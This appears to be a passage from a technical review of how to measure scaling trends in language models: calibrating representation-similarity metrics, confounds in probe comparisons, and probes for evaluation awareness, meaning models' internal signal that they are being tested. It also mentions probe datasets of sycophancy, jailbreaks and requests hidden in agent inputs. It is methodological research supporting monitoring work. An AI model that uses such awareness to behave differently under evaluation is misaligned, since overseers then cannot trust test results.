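Unbiased CKA leaves out each item's similarity to itself. Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It takes much more computation, so its figures come from 48 of the pairs, all with DINOv2 vision models.

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow, about 0.002. This is easy to achieve, since two models would score above chance just by separating animals from buildings. But the tendency of more capable models to have higher CKA scores mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other. They found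 the same contrast between CKA and mKNN when they compared language models with video models.

Huh and colleagues had relied on mKNN and had already reported a weaker trend for global metrics, so this result is less damaging to their paper than it may seem. A correlation of 0.45 is also positive, although Gröger and colleagues describe the calibrated scores as showing no systematic increase.

They also argue that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Part of the evidence is a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. Its raw scores were near 1 for every pair of models and fell to about zero after calibration. But under such a metric, each item may be similar only to itself. The metric would then give any two models a score near 1 and have little chance of detecting shared distances.

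They acknowledge two limits. First, shuffling treats the items as exchangeable. If the data contained twenty photographs of the same football match with nearly identical captions, those items would not be independent, and an ordinary shuffle could set the threshold too low. The solution is to shuffle within such groups or to move each group as a whole. Second, similarity has no ground-truth scale. Calibration provides a meaningful zero, but it doesn't establish how similar two models with a score of 0.3 are.

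### Whether the calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. The real maximum comes from the best-matching layer pair, but the shuffled maximum usually comes from the pair with the highest baseline, which may be a different pair. The following invented example has two layers and ignores random variation between shuffles.

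| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A: real score (baseline) | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.10) |
| Layer B: real score (baseline) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.45) |
| Highest real score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Highest baseline | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Layer A calibrated by itself | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Layer A is more similar in the large model, by any standard, but the calibrated maximum falls because layer B's baseline has risen.

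Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between score and model size, averaged over 17 vision models. Calibrating the maximum changed the CKA trend from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. This fits their explanation, since Pythia was the only family in which the raw score grew faster than the highest baseline, at 0.024 versus 0.006 per doubling of model size. When they compared fixed layers instead, halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

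Their evidence also has weaknesses. They included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They had predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the sign flipped and the trend came out at −0.88. The fixed-layer results also depend on whether extreme values are cut off before the vectors are normalised. Huh and colleagues did this because a few components of a transformer's activation vectors can be far larger than the rest. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with this step, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it.

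Calibration should hardly affect unbiased CKA, because its baseline is zero at every pair of layers and Shi and colleagues' formula implies that its shuffled scores on 1,024 items are typically only about 0.0014 away from zero. In their four model families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. Yet Gröger and colleagues report that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The two papers calculate trends differently, one across all model families together and the other within each family, but this would matter only if the models' scores were within a few thousandths of each other.

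The shuffling test remains valid for its original purpose of deciding whether two models are more similar than chance. It is less reliable for comparing how much similarity there is at different model sizes when the reported score is a maximum. On current evidence, a rise in raw CKA is not enough to show convergence, but a flat calibrated maximum doesn't rule it out. The safest approach is to choose the layers before seeing any scores and to report their calibrated scores next to the calibrated maximum.

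### What kind of similarity is left

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers all items and depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a global metric that ignores the sizes of distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. The tree is built by linking the closest pair of items, then repeatedly adding the next shortest link that joins two unconnected groups, until everything is connected. With 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

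On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with mKNN across pairs was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, which cuts a link's weight to 0.39 if its lengths differ by 10%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the trend with capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

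The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with a single neighbour. Only the remaining links, which join groups of items, could show global agreement. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number rises with model size.

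### A low baseline does not settle the question

The mKNN trend remained after calibration, and chance can explain very little of it, but the trend still depends on the number of items. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 original images and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Among a million items, the trend with language-model capability disappeared. It came back when they increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the same proportion as in the original study.

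The ten nearest of 1,024 items may not be close at all. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbor may be the same item in both models because it is the only other car. In a large collection, its nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Both neighbors are reasonable, but they don't match. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the "local" similarity that survived calibration is agreement on broad categories. Shi and colleagues agree that at least part of the fall comes from comparing items at shorter distances. But larger collections don't reduce every score this much, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections.

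Huh and colleagues had suggested that short captions might limit alignment because they leave out much of what an image shows, and they found that longer captions did improve it. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even then, vision and language models' agreement on the full ranking of distances was only 51–58% as high as the agreement between two vision models.

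In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep a version of the hypothesis but agree that global metrics give it limited support and that mKNN depends too much on sample size. They favour information imbalance, which measures how highly each item's nearest neighbours in one model rank in the other. It is 0 for identical representations and 1 for unrelated ones, so it has a known null baseline.

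Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line relating alignment to capability in the older language models and used it to predict alignment in newer ones. When they measured capability with science, mathematics, general-knowledge or logic questions, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because alignment had levelled off. The result held when they left out models with extra training after the initial text-prediction stage. But when they measured capability by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion, as Huh and colleagues had, the trend partly continued.

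## Comparing probes across models of different width

Researchers can apply the same similarity formula to every model, but they have to train a new probe for each one, and a wider model's probe has more weights. In the Qwen2.5 series, the simplest kind of probe has 896 weights on the smallest model and 8,192 on the largest. If the larger probe scores higher, the larger model may represent the property more clearly, or the probe may just be better at fitting labels because it has more weights.

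### What extra weights do to a score

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can fit random labels. Take *n* examples, each a vector of *d* numbers, with no accidental alignments among them. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort them into two classes, and a classifier with *d* weights can reproduce

2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)]

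of them, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The share of labellings it can fit is therefore the probability of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

With 2,000 examples there are 1,999 tosses, which give 999.5 heads on average with a standard deviation of about 22. At width 4,096 the limit is higher than the number of tosses, so the probe can fit any labels perfectly. At width 768 a perfect fit would require the number of heads to be more than ten standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁵. The probability of a perfect fit rises abruptly around a width of 1,000, half the number of examples, from about 1% at width 950 to 99% at width 1,050. A probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which has a width of 896, would almost never fit 2,000 random labels perfectly, while a probe on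 the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which has a width of 1,536, almost always would.

Training accuracy is therefore useless for comparing models of different width. Penalising large probe weights, as most researchers do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

The extra weights do not by themselves raise accuracy on new examples. A probe that fits 2,000 random labels perfectly still predicts new ones only at chance. When the property is real, extra weights can even lower the held-out score. Suppose two classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, and all the other components are independent noise. An ideal probe would have an AUROC of 0.92 at any width. But a probe built from the difference between the class averages, like the one Heidari and colleagues use, picks up a little noise from every component. With *n* labels and width *d*, its AUROC is about Φ(4/√(8 + 8*d*/*n*)),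 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training labels | AUROC at width 768 | AUROC at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

A researcher with 100 labels would conclude that the wider model represents the property less clearly, although both models represent it equally well. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the drop in score from added width is usually smaller than this. Still, added width can lower or raise a held-out score, by an amount that depends on the number of labels.

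### Held-out scores that rise anyway

Held-out scores can be too high if the test examples share something with the training examples that a probe can memorise. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a case of this with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained classifiers to predict each word's grammatical role from the network's activations, using 45 part-of-speech tags in one task and 1,327 finer categories in the other. Their baseline was an untrained LSTM with random weights.

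With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on the first task and 8 points behind on the second. With 1% of the labels, it fell below every trained network and below a simple rule that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of labels could recognise neighbouring words from the activations and memorise which tags went with them. To check this, they trained classifiers to name the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network's activations than on any trained network's.

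Wieting and Kiela extended the idea to whole sentences in *No Training Required* (2019), using encoders that use random weights to combine word vectors. Trained encoders did only slightly better. The same year, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych listed comparing sentence vectors with different numbers of dimensions as a common pitfall in evaluation. An untrained copy of each model, with the same width and number of layers, shows how much of a scaling trend comes from size alone.

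Shortening every vector to the same length can create a trend of its own. In the example above, randomly projecting the 4,096 components onto 768 would lower the ideal AUROC from 0.92 to 0.73, because most of the useful direction would be lost along with the noise, while the narrower model would lose nothing. Using the labels to choose which directions to keep avoids this loss. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 models for whether an answer was correct and found that two to eight such directions were enough to match a probe on the full vector to within 0.02 AUROC. But choosing them still requires fitting every component of the vector, so a wider model keeps whatever advantage or disadvantage it had.

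### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed part-of-speech tag, so "run" might always be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

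Each word must keep the same tag throughout, so that a probe that memorises the tags can score above chance on the test set, where most words also occur in training. If the researchers had shuffled the labels over individual examples, as in the calibration of similarity metrics, the probe would have learned nothing that applied to new sentences and would have scored at chance on them.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The accuracies below are percentages on held-out sentences.

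| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units got almost 93% of the random tags right, so its 97% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing the probe to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and removed much of the memorisation. Dropout, a common method for preventing overfitting, hardly helped.

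The last two rows are closest to a comparison between models. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real task, but it is much worse for memorising random tags, so its probe must rely more on grammatical information. Real-task accuracy could similarly hide or exaggerate differences between model sizes. If wider models make individual words easier to recognise, that alone will raise real-task accuracy, and running a control task at every size would show this.

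A good control task preserves whichever shortcut the probe might use, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching (copying an activation vector from a chain of thought into another run of the model) will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often at early positions in the chain than at late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels within each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

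Picking the best layer on the test set inflates probe scores just as it inflates similarity scores. If the probes performed at chance on 200 test examples and the layers were independent, the best of 24 layers would reach about 57% accuracy and the best of 80 about 59%. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) excluded one of their older plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. Cho and colleagues checked for this problem by choosing the layer and the number of dimensions on separate data. AUROC changed by 0.005 for one model and 0.026 for another, which is small compared with most of the differences they report.

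### Is a more powerful probe a problem?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But low selectivity doesn't show the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads a property by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 94% of real part-of-speech tags right but also 74% of random ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Activations also contain the word's identity, which a method that makes good use of the model will find.

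Pimentel and colleagues object more fundamentally in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They see a probe as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. The true amount is at least

(uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations) − (the probe's average loss on new examples)

with both terms in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and brings this estimate closer to the truth, so researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large it is. They also criticise the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor comparison for real language.

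This argument is right if the question is how much information the activations contain, or if the aim is to build the best possible monitor. But following it makes scaling trends harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Models of very different sizes might then contain the same information about a property. Probe studies can compare how easily a given kind of probe, trained on a given number of labels, extracts that information.

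Voita and Titov proposed a measure of how easily a probe can learn labels from activations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In their setup, a sender transmits the labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first block without compression, trains a probe on it, and uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. Before each later block, the sender retrains the probe on all the labels sent so far. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gave that label, and the description length is the total number of bits sent.

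Suppose two models each have 1,000 labels with two equally likely values. One model's probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. The other model's probe guesses for the first 800 labels and then does the same. The final probes are equally good, but the description lengths are 167 and 815 bits. Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with low selectivity, and report that it doesn't need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does. The result still depends on the total number of labels, since a longer series gives more weight to final performance and less to the start.

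### A power law in probe error

Wu and Wei measured how probe error changes with model size and the number of labels. They used 20 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, from five series. For each model, they trained probes on ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and tested them on 36,000 new examples. They used the last-token probe from the background section and a probe called CC++, which reads every layer at every token. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has almost thirty times as many weights as the last-token probe.

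The study uses six new datasets, covering false statements, agreement with a user's false claims, violations of a given policy, harmful requests, and the same requests hidden inside jailbreaks or in data that an agent reads. Existing datasets were too easy. On 14 public ones, a classifier given only which words and word pairs were present had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. The new datasets consist of minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label.

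With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on true and false statements fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. Wu and Wei describe this error floor with a power law, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions:

*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*^(−α)

For this task, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. A second equation adds the number of labels, *D*:

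*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. Adding labels shrinks the fraction towards zero and brings the error closer to the floor. The constant *B*, which is 3,400 for this task, determines how many labels that takes. The equation gives the following errors for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

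| Labels | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.498 | 0.467 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.280 | 0.076 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 3.0 |

The same models give three different trends depending on the number of labels. A researcher with 32 labels would report that size hardly matters, one with 1,000 would report a steep improvement, and one with a million would report an improvement about half as large. The choice of scale matters here too, because the ratio between the errors is largest at 10,000 labels.

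Each of these researchers would be right about their own probes, but only the last would be close to measuring the error floor. With few labels, the trend mostly shows how quickly probes learn on each model. Researchers can also report how many labels a probe needs to reach a fixed error. For an error of 0.20 on this task, a probe needs about 310,000 labels on the smallest model and about 480 on the largest.

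The equation is an approximation with a typical error of 0.03 and a largest error of 0.115, so the difference in the first row is within its margin of error. It also applies only to the CC++ probe. With 32 labels on the largest model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than that of CC++. A study using that simpler probe would have found a large effect of model size even with 32 labels.

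With the most labels available, error fell with model size for both probes in all 30 combinations of task and model series. The slope varied a lot between series. On the true and false statements, each doubling of model size multiplied the CC++ error by 0.76 to 0.93. Slopes fitted over narrow size ranges were unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one case the larger model was slightly worse. The slope stabilised once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

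### Is it the models or the width?

Several results in Wu and Wei's appendices count against the idea that larger models do better only because their probes have more weights. In the earlier calculation, wider probes needed more labels, but in the Qwen2.5 models they needed fewer. The last-token probe on the smallest model needs about 1,800 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, while the one on the largest needs about 15, despite having nine times as many weights. Giving the probe a hidden layer of 256 units, which adds weights without changing the model, didn't help either, changing its AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 models.

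Following one model during training gives the most direct evidence, because its width stays the same. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the last-token probe's error on true and false statements fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.111 in the released model. The probe had the same number of weights each time, so the fall shows that it responds to what a model has learned, although we can't tell from this how much of the difference between model sizes has the same cause.

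Width is harder to rule out. In Qwen2.5 it grows roughly as *N* to the power 0.44, which is close to the √*N* in the second equation. When Wu and Wei replaced the number of parameters in that part of the equation with width, its predictions were typically off by 0.024 instead of 0.023. They also predicted each model's error from the other models. Parameter count and width predicted it about equally well across the six tasks, and width did better on the true and false statements. We therefore can't tell from these data whether probes learn faster because a model has more parameters or because its vectors have more dimensions.

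Two of the Qwen2.5 models have the same width, 5,120, but 14 and 32 billion parameters. The last-token probe needs almost the same number of labels on each to get halfway to its floor, 65 and 63, which suggests that width sets the speed of learning. But the CC++ probe reached an error of 0.10 with fewer labels on the larger model in all six tasks. That probe also reads more layers in the larger model, so this one pair isn't enough to tell whether width alone sets the speed. A safety team choosing a monitor can ignore this question because each model's width is fixed, but the answer matters for the claim that larger models represent truth or harm more clearly.

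The minimal pairs rule out many other explanations. Both examples in a pair have the same topic, style and surrounding text, so a probe can't use these to tell them apart. In the false statements, the wrong answer is always the right answer for someone else, so most words don't reveal the label. The test statements also involve different relations from the training ones, so memorised sentence patterns would help little. A probe might be trained on birthplaces and tested on military service.

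Spelling cues remain in two of the test set's relations, where a classifier that saw a single statement could partly guess the answer, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61. One of these relations links a person to their given name, which often resembles the full name in the statement. Wu and Wei kept both relations, so some of the improvement with size could come from how larger models handle spelling.

Minimal pairs also can't separate how clearly a model represents truth from how many facts it has learned. If a model never learned where Bruce Darnell served in the military, no probe can find in it whether a statement about his service is true. To reduce this problem, the sycophancy dataset includes only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model classifies correctly in both the true and the false version. About one in eight pairs passed. Random yes-or-no answers would pass one in four, so many of those pairs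 may have passed by chance.

Wu and Wei state that they ran no control tasks. This matters less for the statements and the sycophancy examples, because the test relations don't appear in training and there is less to memorise. It matters more for the harmful requests and the two datasets built from them, where related wording appears in both training and test. While the dataset was being written, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful version than only in the harmless one. Editing reduced this surplus to 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs. One such word has little effect, but a probe can add up many weak cues, and a probe on a wider model may recognise them better. A suitable control would give each distinctive word a random label, label the pairs accordingly, and train the same probes at every model size. Without this control, nobody knows how much of the trend on harmful requests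 comes from individual words.

### A trend that levels off

Probe accuracy doesn't always improve smoothly with model size. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models prompts that assign tasks to six people, followed by distracting text and a question about one person's task. They trained a probe to read the right task from the middle layer. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. At the end of the models' training, probe accuracy was about that level for the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and 65–71% for those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. The researchers left out the 2.8-billion model because its published checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

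Width does not explain this pattern well. It doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 between the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and accuracy jumps. It doubles again by 6.9 billion parameters, but accuracy stays about the same. Accuracy also rose during training in all three larger models, although their width was constant.

The plateau is less certain than the jump. A second version of the experiment used separate data to choose the layer instead of always using the middle one, and accuracy for the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 97%. The similar scores at the middle layer may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than how well the models keep track of the tasks. Five model sizes are also too few to locate a threshold.

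Cho and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on three models with fewer than a billion parameters, and 0.91 to 0.97 on eight larger ones, with no clear order by size among the eight. All three small models, and none of the larger ones, are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so the gap could come from newer training data and methods as easily as from size.

### Running the comparison

1. Decide what a probe could memorise, such as words, questions or types of fact, and keep each of these entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights on a third set of examples. The wording of the prompts needs its own check.
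2. Train probes on the same numbers of labels for every model, with at least three numbers that span a factor of 100 or more, and plot one learning curve per model. If a curve is still falling at its right-hand end, the last point is not an error floor, and the number of labels needed for a fixed error is a safer comparison.
3. At every size, train the same probe on a control task and on an untrained copy of the model. Report these scores beside the real one, as well as the difference, because a difference between accuracies shrinks when both are close to 100%.
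4. Look for models with the same width and different numbers of parameters, such as the Pythia models with 1.0 and 1.4 billion. Checkpoints from a single model's training also keep the width constant.
5. Use at least four sizes from one model series, with the largest at least ten times the size of the smallest.

If the control score rises with model size as much as the real score does, the trend probably comes from the measurement. If the control score stays flat and larger models still do better after the learning curves level off, the trend probably comes from the models. If the models differ only when the probes are trained on few labels, the researcher should report a trend in how quickly probes learn.

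## Varying the prompts and analysis choices that a method leaves open

The next check is to repeat the measurement with other prompts and analysis settings that the method equally allows, and see whether the trend holds. Conflicting results on evaluation awareness show how much can depend on these choices. One study found that larger models have a stronger internal signal that they are being tested, while another found that this signal falls or fluctuates with size within a model series. A third got both rising and falling trends from the same four models by rewording the prompts.

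### How the probe works

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed the method behind all three studies. Like the direction described in the background section, theirs is the difference between two average activation vectors. Their version has four steps:

1. Ask the model about 200 questions, such as whether it is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Run each question twice, once followed by the answer that it is a test and once by the opposite answer.
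2. In every layer, record the activation vector at the answer's token. Average the vectors for the "test" answers, subtract the average for the others, and scale the result to length one.
3. Give the model 400 test items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them from evaluations and half from ordinary use. Project the activation vector of every token onto the direction, and average over the tokens to get one score per item.
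4. Calculate the AUROC in each layer and report the highest.

Nguyen and colleagues tried six sets of contrasting prompts on a single model with 70 billion parameters. The best AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the set, so the choice of prompts alone changed the model's score by as much as 0.19.

### Two studies with different trends

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the distance of AUROC from 0.5 rises with model size as a power law, but the points are scattered. The correlation with model size is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.85 if the 15 models are treated as independent.

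Chaudhary, Su and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis and put their results in an appendix. The small Qwen models had scored unusually high, and earlier studies suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. The researchers still name Qwen as one of two families they set out to study in the abstract of a forum post about the paper.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and tested it at more sizes. Manek also asked each model directly whether an item came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures.

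| Model series | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC of the probe | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | 0.560, 0.492, 0.475, 0.590, 0.615, 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 0.770, 0.610, 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 | 0.508, 0.515 |

The probe's AUROC falls steadily in Gemma 2 as model size increases. In Qwen2.5 it rises, drops at 7 billion parameters and partly recovers. The larger Gemma 2 models also did worse when asked directly, so the probe is probably not the only reason for their decline. However, Manek tried only one wording of the direct question. Manek found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test items. Given the first 60% of an item, they reproduced the rest about as poorly as the other models did.

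Manek's main claim is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. This is hard to establish because several layers often have nearly the same AUROC. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the most extreme case.

### Thirty-six ways to contrast a test with ordinary use

Noël kept the method fixed and varied the text that tells the model it is in a test or in ordinary use. The study used six framings of each kind, which gave 36 pairs, and kept the tasks the same across all framings. One test framing describes a supervised trial in which human overseers watch the session. The table compares it with three ordinary-use framings on four Qwen2.5 models. The scores are distances of AUROC from 0.5.

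| Description of ordinary use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat that nobody records or grades | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

On the same four models, the trend rises with the first description and falls with the last.

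Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Extreme correlations are common with only four points. If the scores of four models are normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Such correlations average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.58. The 36 that Noël lists average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.59, so together they show no sign of a trend in either direction on these models.

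The individual slopes are still more than random noise. Noël repeatedly split the test items into halves and calculated each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of items, so the differences between pairs mostly persist on new items. Some framings also produce correlations that mostly have the same sign. When the private chat is the example of ordinary use, five of the six correlations are negative and the sixth is zero. A test framing about certification gives five negative correlations out of six, while one about a leaderboard gives four positive ones.

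Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a series from another developer. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to nearly 1 on Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly 1 on OLMo-2. Most were positive (67% on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo-2), which is weak evidence that evaluation awareness really rises with size in those series. But a researcher who picked one pair at random would still find a falling trend about one time in three on Qwen3 and one in six on OLMo-2.

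The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but on different halves of the tasks, are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees.

### Separating the models from the prompts

To work out how much of a score comes from the model, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972. Suppose several teachers grade the same essays. The essays are the objects of measurement. The teachers are a facet, meaning a condition that researchers could have chosen differently without changing what they wanted to measure. The variance of the grades then splits into variance components:

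- Some essays are better than others, whoever grades them.
- Some teachers are stricter than others with every essay.
- Teachers disagree about which essays are better. This is the interaction between teachers and essays, and with one grade per teacher and essay it also includes random error.

A strict teacher who grades every essay lowers all the grades equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes when there is an interaction between teacher and essay, meaning that each teacher prefers different essays. The remedy is to use more teachers, because the same teacher grading everything again would mostly repeat the same preferences.

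Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which language models grade 120 pieces of writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But if the grades are meant to hold for other models and prompts too, the reliability of a single run is only 0.74. Five runs with the same model and prompt raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

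In Noël's study, the language models are the objects of measurement, while the pairs of framings and the test items are facets. If a researcher averages the scores over *k* pairs and *n* blocks of items, then

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *P*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*))

*M* is the variance between models, *P* is the interaction between models and pairs of framings, *I* is the interaction between models and items, and *R* is the remaining error. Differences that affect every model equally don't appear in the formula, because they can't change a ranking or a slope. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80.

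For the usual design, with one pair of framings and one sample of items, Noël estimates a reliability of 0.018. Adding items would hardly help, because the last two terms disappear as *n* grows but *P* remains. The reliability therefore cannot rise above *M*/(*M* + *P*), or 0.021, so *P* is about 47 times as large as *M*. Adding pairs of framings shrinks *P*/*k*, and the reliability then approaches 0.541 with the existing items. The remaining error comes from *I*/*n*, which only more items can reduce.

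The models' rankings show the same problem, and comparing them doesn't require a statistical model of the variance. Kendall's *W* measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. For the rankings of the four models across the 36 pairs, *W* was 0.07. In simulated studies with the same number of models and pairs, where the models really differed, the median was 0.74. Noël also reports that the models account for only 0.8% of the total variance, though that total includes differences that affect every model equally and so can't create a trend.

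### How many prompts are enough

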